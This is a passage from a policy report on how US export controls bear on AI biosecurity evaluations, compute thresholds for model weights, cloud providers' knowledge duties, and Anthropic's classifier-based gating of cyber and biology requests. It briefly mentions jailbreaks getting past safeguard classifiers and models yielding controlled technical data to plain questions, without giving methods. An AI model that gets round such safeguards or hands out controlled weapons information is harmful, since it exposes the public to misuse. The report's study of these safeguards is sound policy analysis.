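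Bloomfield and colleagues are American lawyers, two of whom used to work at the State Department. They point out that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed models whose biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts. Many of the people best qualified to test such models are citizens of Canada, Britain or EU countries. An export licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their evaluations in weeks. A company can wait and let its competitors release first, leave its foreign experts out, or go ahead without a licence and risk penalties. Bloomfield and colleagues don't name an evaluation that the law stopped, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

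### One evaluation with a mixed team

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model. An American leads the team, which also includes a British biologist and a South African engineer. The deemed-export rule applies to the biologist and the engineer because they are on temporary work visas. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, it would not apply if they were naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

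US export law controls only some information. The EAR cover "technology", which here means information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed pathogen or toxin. The ITAR cover "technical data", which is similar information about agents designed or modified for military use. Most of what the team handles, such as textbook questions and software for running the test, would probably be neither.

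The first risk comes at the planning meeting. When the biologist explains where novices usually fail, that is not an export to her, because she is supplying the information. But if the American replies with unpublished details about producing a listed pathogen, the reply may be an export, even though nobody wrote anything down.

When the team writes its prompts, a short question usually reveals little, but some tests give the model part of a laboratory procedure and ask for the rest. If the part in the prompt is controlled and unpublished, sharing the prompt with the engineer could be an export. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a Canadian who designs prompts to elicit a dangerous protocol. The model's answer seems to be the greater risk in that case, since the Canadian already knows what the prompts contain.

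The model's answers are the hardest part to manage, because nobody knows whether an answer is controlled until a specialist has read it. The specialist on this team is British, so by the time she recognises a controlled answer, the company has already released it to her. The American could read every answer first, but he may not know enough biology to judge it. Classifying technical information typically takes hours of expert work, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, and an automated test may produce thousands of answers.

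The scoring rubric and the logs may also be controlled. If the engineer opens the log of a run in which the model succeeded to find out why the testing software crashed, the company may have exported the log's contents to South Africa.

The final report could be an export too. Emailing it to a British colleague elsewhere in California would be a deemed export to Britain, and sending it to UK AISI in London would be an ordinary export. The scores alone are much safer to share. BIS does not control information outside its definition of technology, and a score of 74% contains no information on how to produce a pathogen. The company could circulate the scores and keep the answers in a restricted annex, but an outside expert could not check whether the team had marked the answers correctly.

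Export controls may still apply after the test, when the company tries to fix the problems it found. Engineers who train a safeguard classifier need examples of the answers it should block, and some of those examples may be controlled.

### The EAR and ITAR routes

Which regime applies depends on the subject of the information, which a team often can't know before the model answers. A conversation might begin with a listed pathogen, which falls under the EAR, and move on to its modification for military use, which may fall under the ITAR. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) handles ITAR applications, separately from BIS.

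| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Country to which a deemed export goes | The person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency | Every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency |
| British biologist | Usually no licence | Authorisation required |
| South African engineer | Licence usually required | Authorisation required |
| Sharing with allied governments | License Exception GOV, within limits | Exemptions for some allies, but not for information on biological agents |
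| Repeated sharing | Multi-year licence for named recipients | Multi-year authorisation for named recipients |

The biologist faces fewer restrictions under the EAR because Britain belongs to the Australia Group, a forum of governments that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) puts its membership at 42 countries and the European Union. For many controlled items, BIS requires a licence for every destination except these countries. In December 2023, BIS's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) extended this treatment by removing controls on specified pathogens and toxins going to members. A separate provision covers a few toxins and the technology for producing them, so the company has to check what the information is about as well as the person's nationality.

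License Exception GOV lets exporters share some controlled items with governments without a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest it for foreign agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefence or counterproliferation. Its text, in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, shows that it would help fewer evaluators than this suggests. One provision, for exporters who support a US government programme with a foreign government, excludes anything controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons. Another covers official use by agencies of cooperating governments, which might include UK AISI, but the company would have to check the list of exclusions. Neither provision helps the British biologist, because she works for a private company.

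The US government has more freedom when it does the sharing itself. The GOV exception covers exports that a US agency makes to carry out an authorised programme with foreign governments. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, could perhaps use it to send its own findings to UK AISI. It could not use the exception to forward a report on a company's behalf, because the exception does not apply when an agency acts as a transmittal agent for someone outside the US government.

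The ITAR route is much stricter. DDTC must authorise almost every export of controlled technical data to a foreign person. The ITAR have some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents. The ITAR's broader definition of nationality, set out in Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a glossary for university staff, can also complicate an application. If the British biologist was once a Chinese citizen, the EAR would treat a release to her as an export to Britain alone, but the ITAR would treat it as an export to China as well.

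Both agencies can issue multi-year authorisations, which weakens the complaint about delay. A company with a stable team could apply once, wait a month or two, and then test several models under the same approval. But an ITAR authorisation covers specified technical data, and evaluators don't know before the test what the model will produce. A company would also have to apply again when it hired a new foreign specialist.

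The remaining option is to let only US persons see controlled material. Permanent residents count as US persons, so this excludes fewer people than a citizens-only rule, but it may still exclude the best person for the job. It can also end a project's exclusion for fundamental research. According to Berkeley Lab's staff guidance, *Export Classifications*, researchers lose that exclusion if they accept citizenship-based restrictions on who may take part. This matters mainly to university groups that plan to publish their results.

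### Published facts and new combinations

The EAR's exclusion for public information, set out in eCFR's *Published*, does not require any particular method of publication. The ITAR's equivalent depends on particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and certain university research. A model that only repeats facts from public web pages may therefore output information that is excluded from the EAR but not from the ITAR.

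A company's confidential methods and test results don't qualify under either regime. A model's answer also doesn't become public just because the model is public. As Just Security points out, the model writes each answer for one recipient, while publication means making information available to everybody. This matters most when the answer contains something new, because information the model recites from a textbook is already public, even if the conversation is private.

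New combinations of public facts are harder to classify. Suppose ten papers each describe one part of an industrial process, and none explains how the parts fit together. A model that lists the papers reveals nothing new, but if it works out how the parts fit together, it produces information that nobody had published. Just Security and Bloomfield and colleagues both argue that such information can be subject to export controls. It is unclear whether a model also produces new information when it picks out the useful papers, puts the steps in order and leaves out those that don't work.

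Testers care a great deal about this sort of answer, because a novice may have access to every relevant paper and still not know which to trust. An answer is probably excluded from export controls if it adds nothing to a web search, and is more likely to be controlled if it gives real uplift. The law therefore hinders evaluations most when they find something worrying.

### The rule against supporting weapons work

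A team made up entirely of Americans avoids the deemed-export problem but is still subject to the EAR's separate rule on US persons, which covers any service they know "may assist or benefit" biological weapons work. The rule was narrower in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which required a licence for work a person "knows will directly assist" a biological weapons effort. Under a 2018 statute, BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) then widened the controls on US persons.

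A US person testing a model as part of her job might get it to describe a step towards modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon, and she would know that the answer concerns weapons. The rule prohibits support for somebody's design, development or production of a weapon, but nobody involved in her test is trying to make one. She wants the answer so that her company can block it. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the rule should not cover her, and this seems the better reading.

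A cautious lawyer could still worry about the wording. The rule covers "design", and a prosecutor could argue that a sufficiently detailed plan is a design, whatever the reason for requesting it. "May assist" is a low threshold, especially if the tester's prompts could later leak. The eCFR text has no exception for good-faith testing, although the same section exempts clerical staff and US intelligence operations from some of its chip controls.

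Applying for a licence would be awkward because the tester would have to ask permission to support biological weapons work, and BIS must refuse if the support is material. No licence exceptions apply to this part of the rule, so even if BIS created an exception that let evaluators share results with foreign colleagues, it would still need to say separately that evaluation is not "support".

However, calling the work an evaluation cannot be enough to exempt it. Suppose an American contractor tests a model for a foreign laboratory that she knows is developing a weapon, and hands over the prompts that worked best. The laboratory could use them immediately, and the rule clearly ought to apply. She differs from the company tester in who receives her results and what she knows about the recipient's plans.

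### Liability for what a model tells its users

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that export law can also encourage testing. If a released model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the company may have made an illegal export. A company that takes this possibility seriously has good reason to test the model before releasing it.

This argument depends on treating the company as the exporter, and the law was not written with AI models in mind. The foreign user can't be the exporter, because the user receives the information. Just Security argues that the best candidate is the company that developed the model and gave the user access, at least when it does not release the weights. The company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government need not show fault, so a user's jailbreak would not automatically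 excuse the company.

Some evidence suggests that models can already produce controlled information. The Law Reform Institute, working with a former ITAR classification expert, tested public models from four leading US developers on several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers used plain questions and no jailbreaks, so a determined adversary might have obtained more. But they didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and they withheld the categories for security reasons, so outsiders can't easily verify the result. Khawam and Schnabel both hold senior positions at the institute, so this is not independent support for their argument.

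Liability may give companies only a weak incentive to test. Export rules depend on the user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. A company that blocked every answer that might be controlled would make its model much less useful in engineering and science. If no affordable amount of testing can make a company compliant, liability gives it less reason to pay for more. A test report could also show that the company knew about a problem before release, so some executives might prefer not to have one, even though ignorance wouldn't protect the company from strict civil liability.

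These problems are a reason to change what the law expects of companies. Just Security recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones elsewhere, taking into account what foreign models already provide. Bloomfield and colleagues want the government to keep companies liable for what their released models reveal, while making it easier to share test results within a vetted team.

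Just Security recommends that companies manage internal use with a Technology Control Plan, as universities and defence firms already do. Under the plan, the company logs what staff do with its internal models, screens the people who have access, trains them in export law and audits the arrangement. The plan doesn't replace a licence where the rules require one, but it reduces the chance that the South African engineer accidentally opens a log they shouldn't see.

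### General authorisation or safe harbour

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which regulations the government should change to promote AI (OSTP, 2025). Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied on 27 October. His letter is mostly about energy, manufacturing and government procurement, but he also asked that BIS and DDTC provide "general authorizations" for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work, or confirm that companies don't need them. The request covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as "other sensitive domains". Companies could then test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licensing process.

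The letter does not specify who would do the vetting or what records a company would have to keep. Lehane was more specific in his next request, for legal immunity when companies test whether their models produce child sexual abuse material. He proposed strict containment, with protocols that the Justice Department or a similarly reputable body would clear in advance. It is hard to see why testing for weapons knowledge should have looser conditions.

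Bloomfield and colleagues proposed more detailed terms five weeks later. They want BIS and DDTC to start by issuing guidance that explains which licences evaluators need, including longer-term ones, and confirms that good-faith biosecurity evaluations do not fall under the US-person rule. They also want the agencies to review evaluators' applications faster and guarantee response times. The agencies could do much of this without changing the regulations.

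Their second proposal is a safe harbour, consisting of an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption. Approved organisations could then test with foreign specialists without a licence for each case. The possible conditions include:

- limiting the foreign specialists to people from specified low-risk countries;
- screening staff and following biosecurity protocols;
- keeping evaluation records for the government to review;
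- periodic audits to check that the organisation still meets the conditions.

These conditions would make a false claim of "safety testing" easier to detect. But the records would need strong protection, because they would hold the most dangerous answers from many tests in one place.

The nationality condition would limit what the safe harbour achieves. If the low-risk countries were roughly the members of the Australia Group, the British biologist would benefit mainly under the ITAR, since the EAR usually lets her work without a licence already. The South African engineer would gain nothing under either regime and would still need a licence, so guaranteed review times would matter more to him. A government that trusted its screening could admit named individuals from other countries, but that would be close to ordinary licensing.

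### What the agencies have done since

BIS does not appear to have adopted either proposal in its published rules. On 13 August 2026, the US-person rule still had no exception for evaluators and had last been amended in January 2025, before either proposal was made. BIS issued a large new rule in November 2026, but the summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) covers chips, data centres and the repeal of an earlier rule on AI exports, and does not mention model evaluations. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with industry, which makes detailed guidance for evaluators seem less likely.

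It is less clear whether the State Department has acted. Just Security reported that neither DDTC nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, but the article is undated and DDTC may have acted since. Either agency could also have given a company permission privately.

Commerce has shown that it can exempt foreign staff quickly. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. On 26 June a second letter exempted those employees, certain trusted partners and the partners' foreign staff for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The exemption applied to only one model and did not settle how evaluators elsewhere may share dangerous biological answers. National Law Review's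 *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so other companies had no published terms to follow.

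## Supplying chips, model weights and cloud computing for training

A cloud provider that rents out AI chips knows who is paying, how many chips are running and how much data passes between them, but it usually can't see what they are computing. The pattern of activity gives some clues, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while chips that serve a finished model to the public get busier when its users are awake. But some training looks a lot like serving, because the model writes millions of answers and learns from the best ones. A large evaluation also consists of a model writing answers. Even a provider that recognised a training run wouldn't know what the model was for.

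A rule on supplying chips, model weights or cloud computing can set a threshold on the item, such as the size of a model, regardless of its purpose. Or it can make the supplier's duty depend on what the supplier knows about the use. The US government tried the first approach in January 2025 and fell back on the second four months later.

### The 10^26 line

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also controlled the weights of closed models, those whose weights the developer has not published, if training had used at least 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication.

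The rule explains how to count them. For each piece of training data, a simple model with N weights needs 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes

6 × N × D operations.

In a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 34 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning but not data collection.

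BIS used computing to approximate capability because more of it generally produces a better model. It did not control smaller models because companies already stored them worldwide and foreign developers offered similar ones. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), put the threshold at roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the control affected no existing model.

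A threshold of this kind suits cloud providers because they can calculate the most computing a customer could do on the rented chips without looking at the customer's work. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (an assumed rate), 5,000 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^25 in three months, well below the threshold. However, the customer may have done the rest of the training elsewhere, and no single provider would see the total. The number of operations is also a poor guide to some dangers, because a small model trained mainly on biology could be more useful to a weapons maker than a much larger general one.

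BIS would normally refuse to license exports of weights above the threshold. The main exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan, if they stored the weights securely and outside the countries of greatest concern. The rule also exempted these companies' employees from the deemed-export requirement for weights. The British biologist and the South African engineer in the earlier example could therefore have worked with their American employer's weights without a licence, but other controls would still have applied to any information about pathogens they got from the model.

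### The exemption for open weights

BIS did not control published weights. It judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and one such benefit was that small independent groups could use them for safety research. It also knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones.

Under the exemption, a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign company could publish them to everyone without one. BIS also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal a model when one at least as good was free. Each powerful open release would therefore have loosened the control on closed models too. That is consistent with judging risk against what is already available, but it let developers narrow the rule's scope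 by releasing their own models openly.

Developers often train an open model further for a particular job and keep the result private. BIS didn't want to control such a model because of a small change. The derived model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulatory text has 2.5 × 10^25.)

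If a developer starts with an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds 3.5 × 10^25 of its own, the total is 1.55 × 10^26. A quarter of that is about 3.9 × 10^25, which becomes the limit because it is higher than 2.5 × 10^25. The developer's extra training falls below this limit, so the model is exempt even though its total is well over 10^26.

This calculation follows Perkins Coie's reading, which takes 25% of all the training. The regulation is less clear, because it refers to operations "defined in Note 2" and the entry has two notes numbered 2. If the 25% applied only to the original model's training, the limit would be 3 × 10^25 operations and the same developer would need a licence to export the weights.

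The second reading has some support, though BIS gave no worked example that would have settled the question. The rule never controlled a model with a total below 10^26, and a quarter of any larger total is at least 2.5 × 10^25, so the fixed figure would never make a difference on the law firm's reading. The rule's conditions for approved data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also allow fine-tuning of up to 25% of the original model's training.

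### The warning sign for cloud providers

BIS publishes a list of "red flags", facts about a transaction that should make a supplier suspicious. The Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, which applied when a provider supplied computing to help train a model above the threshold and the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 favoured places.

BIS was particularly worried about American subsidiaries of foreign companies. A subsidiary could rent chips from a cloud provider in the United States, train a model there and receive the weights without exporting anything. It could then send the weights to its parent in seconds. BIS warned that if the subsidiary did so without a licence, the cloud provider might have aided and abetted the violation.

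The provider had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, but did not have to turn the customer away. If the customer said yes, the provider had to apply for any licence required or tell the customer to do so before exporting. This combined the two kinds of rule sensibly, since the provider used the threshold to decide when to ask and the customer's answer to determine whether anyone needed a licence. Its weakness was that a customer planning to break the law could falsely answer no.

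Approved data centres had stricter conditions. They could not train a model above the threshold, even in part, for a company based outside the favoured places, though they could still run finished models for it. Their operators would therefore have had to tell training from ordinary use, which providers find hard to do.

### What became of the Diffusion Rule

Companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule's main requirements, which were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and promised a formal notice, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The head of the bureau told staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The older chip controls stayed in force.

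In June 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement, not as repealed. The summary of BIS's later rulemaking on remote access to chips mentions the repeal of an earlier AI export rule, presumably this one. The threshold was never really tested, so nobody knows from experience whether it would have kept weights out of the wrong hands or how much research it would have obstructed.

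### The duty that depends on knowledge

On the same day in May, the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. The guidance applies to models of any size. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a supplier may need a licence when it has "knowledge" that the model will serve one of these purposes. The requirement comes from existing end-use rules, including the rule on US persons who support weapons work.

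The guidance applies to chip sellers as well as cloud providers. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that selling chips to a data centre may require a licence, so a chip seller has to consider who the data centre's customers are.

Under the EAR, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, and the government can infer that awareness if the person deliberately ignored or avoided the facts. A cloud provider therefore can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

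Lawyers disagreed about how much the guidance changed. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argued that the guidance itself gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. That seems too strong for the statement on training, because a general warning about military uses in China contains no information about a particular customer. The warning does make it harder for a provider to claim later that a suspicious fact had seemed innocent. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* more accurately describes the documents as guidance, not regulations, and says they increase the checks BIS expects from suppliers.

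BIS listed some of these checks in separate guidance on the diversion of chips. According to the legal alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, suppliers should confirm that a data centre has permission to operate at its location and the infrastructure to run the servers it is buying. They should examine more closely any data centre that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling (again an assumption), 10 megawatts would run about 7,000 chips. At the rate assumed earlier, these chips would take more than a year to reach 10^26 operations, so the extra review covers data centres that could not quickly train a model above the old threshold.

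Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent chips to train a model. If nothing about the company seems unusual, the provider can go ahead. If the provider learns that the company's owner does contract work for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, it should find out who will use the model. BIS's general advice to exporters is to proceed if the answer removes the suspicion, and otherwise to hold off and take the matter to BIS. Once the provider knows that the model is for the agency, or is aware of a high probability that it is, it must stop unless it gets a licence.

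A cloud provider can withdraw assistance more effectively than a chip seller can. It can cut off computing during a training run, though the customer keeps any partly trained weights it has already downloaded. A chip seller that learns of a harmful use after delivery can refuse spare parts and further orders, but the customer still has the chips.

### Remote use of software and chips

The May guidance had to fit with a long-standing BIS position that using a computer remotely is not an export. BIS set out this position in three advisory opinions, which covered computing capacity supplied as a service (2009), a cloud provider's foreign staff (2011) and customers who use software online without downloading it (2014). According to Mayer Brown, the opinions share the principle that remote access to software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The cloud industry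 has relied on these opinions ever since.

The principle makes sense for ordinary software, but it leaves a gap for AI training. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip without a licence may be able to rent the same chip in another country, train a model on it and download the result. On the older view, nobody has exported the chip, because it never moved.

BIS described the May statement as an update to its earlier opinions. The statement closes part of the gap, because the end-use rules can apply to services as well as exports. A US provider that knows its customer is training a model for weapons work may need a licence even if the customer never receives a chip. The guidance gives the provider no reason to stop serving the same customer if it is training a commercial chatbot.

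The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the US Congress, would give BIS clearer authority over the rest. Congress Docket's summary of the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection. According to The Lobby, the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The legislation was still pending at the end of June 2026. If it passed, BIS would still have to write rules before any particular use of a chip required a licence.

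Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS currently lacks this authority. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The sponsors' announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), says only that the current statute does not explicitly address remote access. The Commerce Department has since treated access to a model as an export in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, as though it already had some of this power. BIS's rulemaking on remote access to chips could also change the legal position, whatever the Senate does.

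### Safety research on the scale of development

Some safety research needs as much computing as building a product. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model trained without papers on dangerous pathogens could not help with a biological weapon. The most direct test is to train two large models, one on all the data and one on the filtered data, and compare them. If training each model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the experiment needs twice as much computing as the product alone.

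The Diffusion Rule would have treated the two models identically, because it counted operations regardless of their purpose. But the rule controlled where the weights went, not who could train a model, so an American laboratory could have run the whole experiment in the United States without a licence. It could also have sent the weights to a British company that stored them securely. A Brazilian university would probably not have received the weights, but the laboratory could still have let it use the model online. Online access is enough for most capability tests but not for research that examines the weights.

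Researchers abroad would have had more trouble getting chips. A buyer outside the favoured places could receive about 1,700 high-end chips a year without a licence, provided it was neither based in nor controlled from a country of concern such as China. At the rate assumed earlier, these chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in a year, enough for a lot of useful research. But the two-model experiment would take more than a decade on one year's allowance of chips. A larger order would have needed a licence, even if the chips were for safety research.

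The 25% limit would have restricted evaluations less. Running a finished model is not training, so an evaluator could have tested one for months without adding to its total. Fine-tuning a model to bring out its abilities would have counted, but would rarely have come close to the limit.

The rule's method of counting synthetic data could have unintentionally put small safeguard classifiers over the threshold. BIS wanted to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the closed model's training operations to the new model's total. Safety teams train safeguard classifiers in much the same way, so a tiny classifier trained on the answers of a model above the threshold would also have been above it, at least on a literal reading.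 BIS's introduction to the rule suggests that it meant to exempt weak models like this one, but the regulatory text measures the exemption in operations, and the classifier's total would have been too high once the larger model's operations were added.

The weights of a model trained only for a safety experiment are as easy to copy as any others. The filtered model would be about as good at programming as the unfiltered one, and a thief could try to restore the missing biology knowledge with further training. It is therefore reasonable to control weights regardless of the researcher's purpose, though this may seem unfair. The argument is weaker for computing, because a provider can supply it on the condition that the weights never leave its data center.

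The knowledge duty is less of a burden for most safety researchers. A university with no military connections could rent enough chips for the two-model experiment without a licence under the May guidance. But the outcome depends more on who the researchers are than on what they are doing. A Chinese laboratory might propose the same experiment in good faith while another department of its university works for the armed forces. The provider can't tell whether the military will eventually use the model. Many providers would refuse, because supplying the computing risks a penalty if they guess wrong and refusing loses them one customer.

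The knowledge duty also gives developers a reason to claim a safety purpose. A developer who wanted more computing could describe an ordinary training run as an experiment on filtered data, and the chips would behave the same way. A provider could test the claim by asking the customer to keep the weights in a secure facility, let an independent researcher inspect the training plan, and delete the weights when the experiment ends. Someone who needs only the experiment's results should be able to accept most of these conditions, but someone building a product could not.

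## How AI companies decide who may use dual-use capabilities

A company that runs its own AI model can read what customers ask and what the model answers, so it can learn much more about their work than a cloud provider that only rents out chips. The AI company can refuse one request and answer the next, make customers prove who they are, or stop serving a business because of who owns it. Anthropic and OpenAI have done all of these things, and each measure requires different evidence.

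### How Fable 5 sorts requests

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cyber work. A US export order interrupted both releases for part of June.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguard classifiers that sort cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. An ambiguous request, such as a search for vulnerabilities, is clearly about security but might serve defence. A harmful request might ask for a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). The classifiers block both kinds, as well as some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for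 any earlier model.

When a request triggers a classifier, Anthropic reduces its help rather than ending it. The user gets a notice, and a weaker model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a finer division into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
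| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems to test them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Similar tasks can fall into different categories. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but blocks them because they help attackers far more. For high-risk work, it says legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and who authorised it.

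The rule on finding vulnerabilities depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many available models could find, because defenders gain more from this than attackers do, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could find. This is a sensible use of uplift as a standard, but it means the rule loosens whenever competitors release better models, much as open releases would have loosened the Diffusion Rule. The rule is also hard to apply, because the classifier has to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find before anybody has found it.

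### What a wider margin costs

Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100, and the company blocks everything above a chosen line. In one day the model receives 10,000 cybersecurity requests, of which 9,900 come from defenders and 100 from attackers. These invented figures show what happens as the company lowers the line and so widens the margin:

| Block scores above | Attackers' requests missed | Defenders' requests refused |
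|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 99 |
| 50 | 5 | 495 |
| 30 | 1 | 1,980 |

Lowering the line from 70 to 50 stops 15 more requests from attackers and refuses 396 more from defenders, or about 26 for each one stopped. Lowering it again to 30 stops only four more and refuses another 1,485, or about 371 for each one stopped. The second step makes sense only if answering one attacker's request does more harm than refusing 371 from defenders. That could easily be true if the attacker wants to shut down a power grid, but probably not if they want to deface a website. It also depends on how much the defenders lose, which is little if the weaker model can do the job and a lot if only the stronger one can find the flaw.

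A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, so a user who gets past the classifier may reach only the probably harmless requests in the margin. In June, Anthropic retrained the classifier to block a jailbreak that outside researchers had reported. The retrained classifier stopped that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

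Safeguards also make outside evaluation harder. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests that ran into Fable 5's safeguards. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The article notes that removing the classifiers wouldn't settle how good Fable 5 is, because the public can't use that version. A regulator interested in dangerous capabilities would still want the score without them, and would need Anthropic's cooperation to get it.

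### The change to biology requests

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question. Its tests had suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Anthropic would send questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Their complaint had some merit, since Anthropic was also promoting Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery.

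Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it had expected to frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. Biologists therefore bore most of the burden of giving everyone else the model early.

To narrow the block, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should stop, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and can give doctors more support with clinical work.

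Moving the line in the invented example always reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic says it both moved the line and improved the classifier. The 85% figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic reports only that it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

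Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic explains that useful and dangerous work often look the same. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Someone who wanted a weapon could describe the work as drug research.

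Anthropic checks who these researchers are through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers vetted scientists looser biology safeguards. The vendor IntuitionLabs described the programme as invitation-only after the September release of Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that researchers can apply. For those still using Fable, IntuitionLabs recommends recording the exact model, the time and any switch to a weaker model. Otherwise a laboratory could unknowingly compare answers from two different models.

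### Project Glasswing

In April, two months before it released Fable 5, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not put its strongest cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. Instead, it chose who could use the model, starting with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

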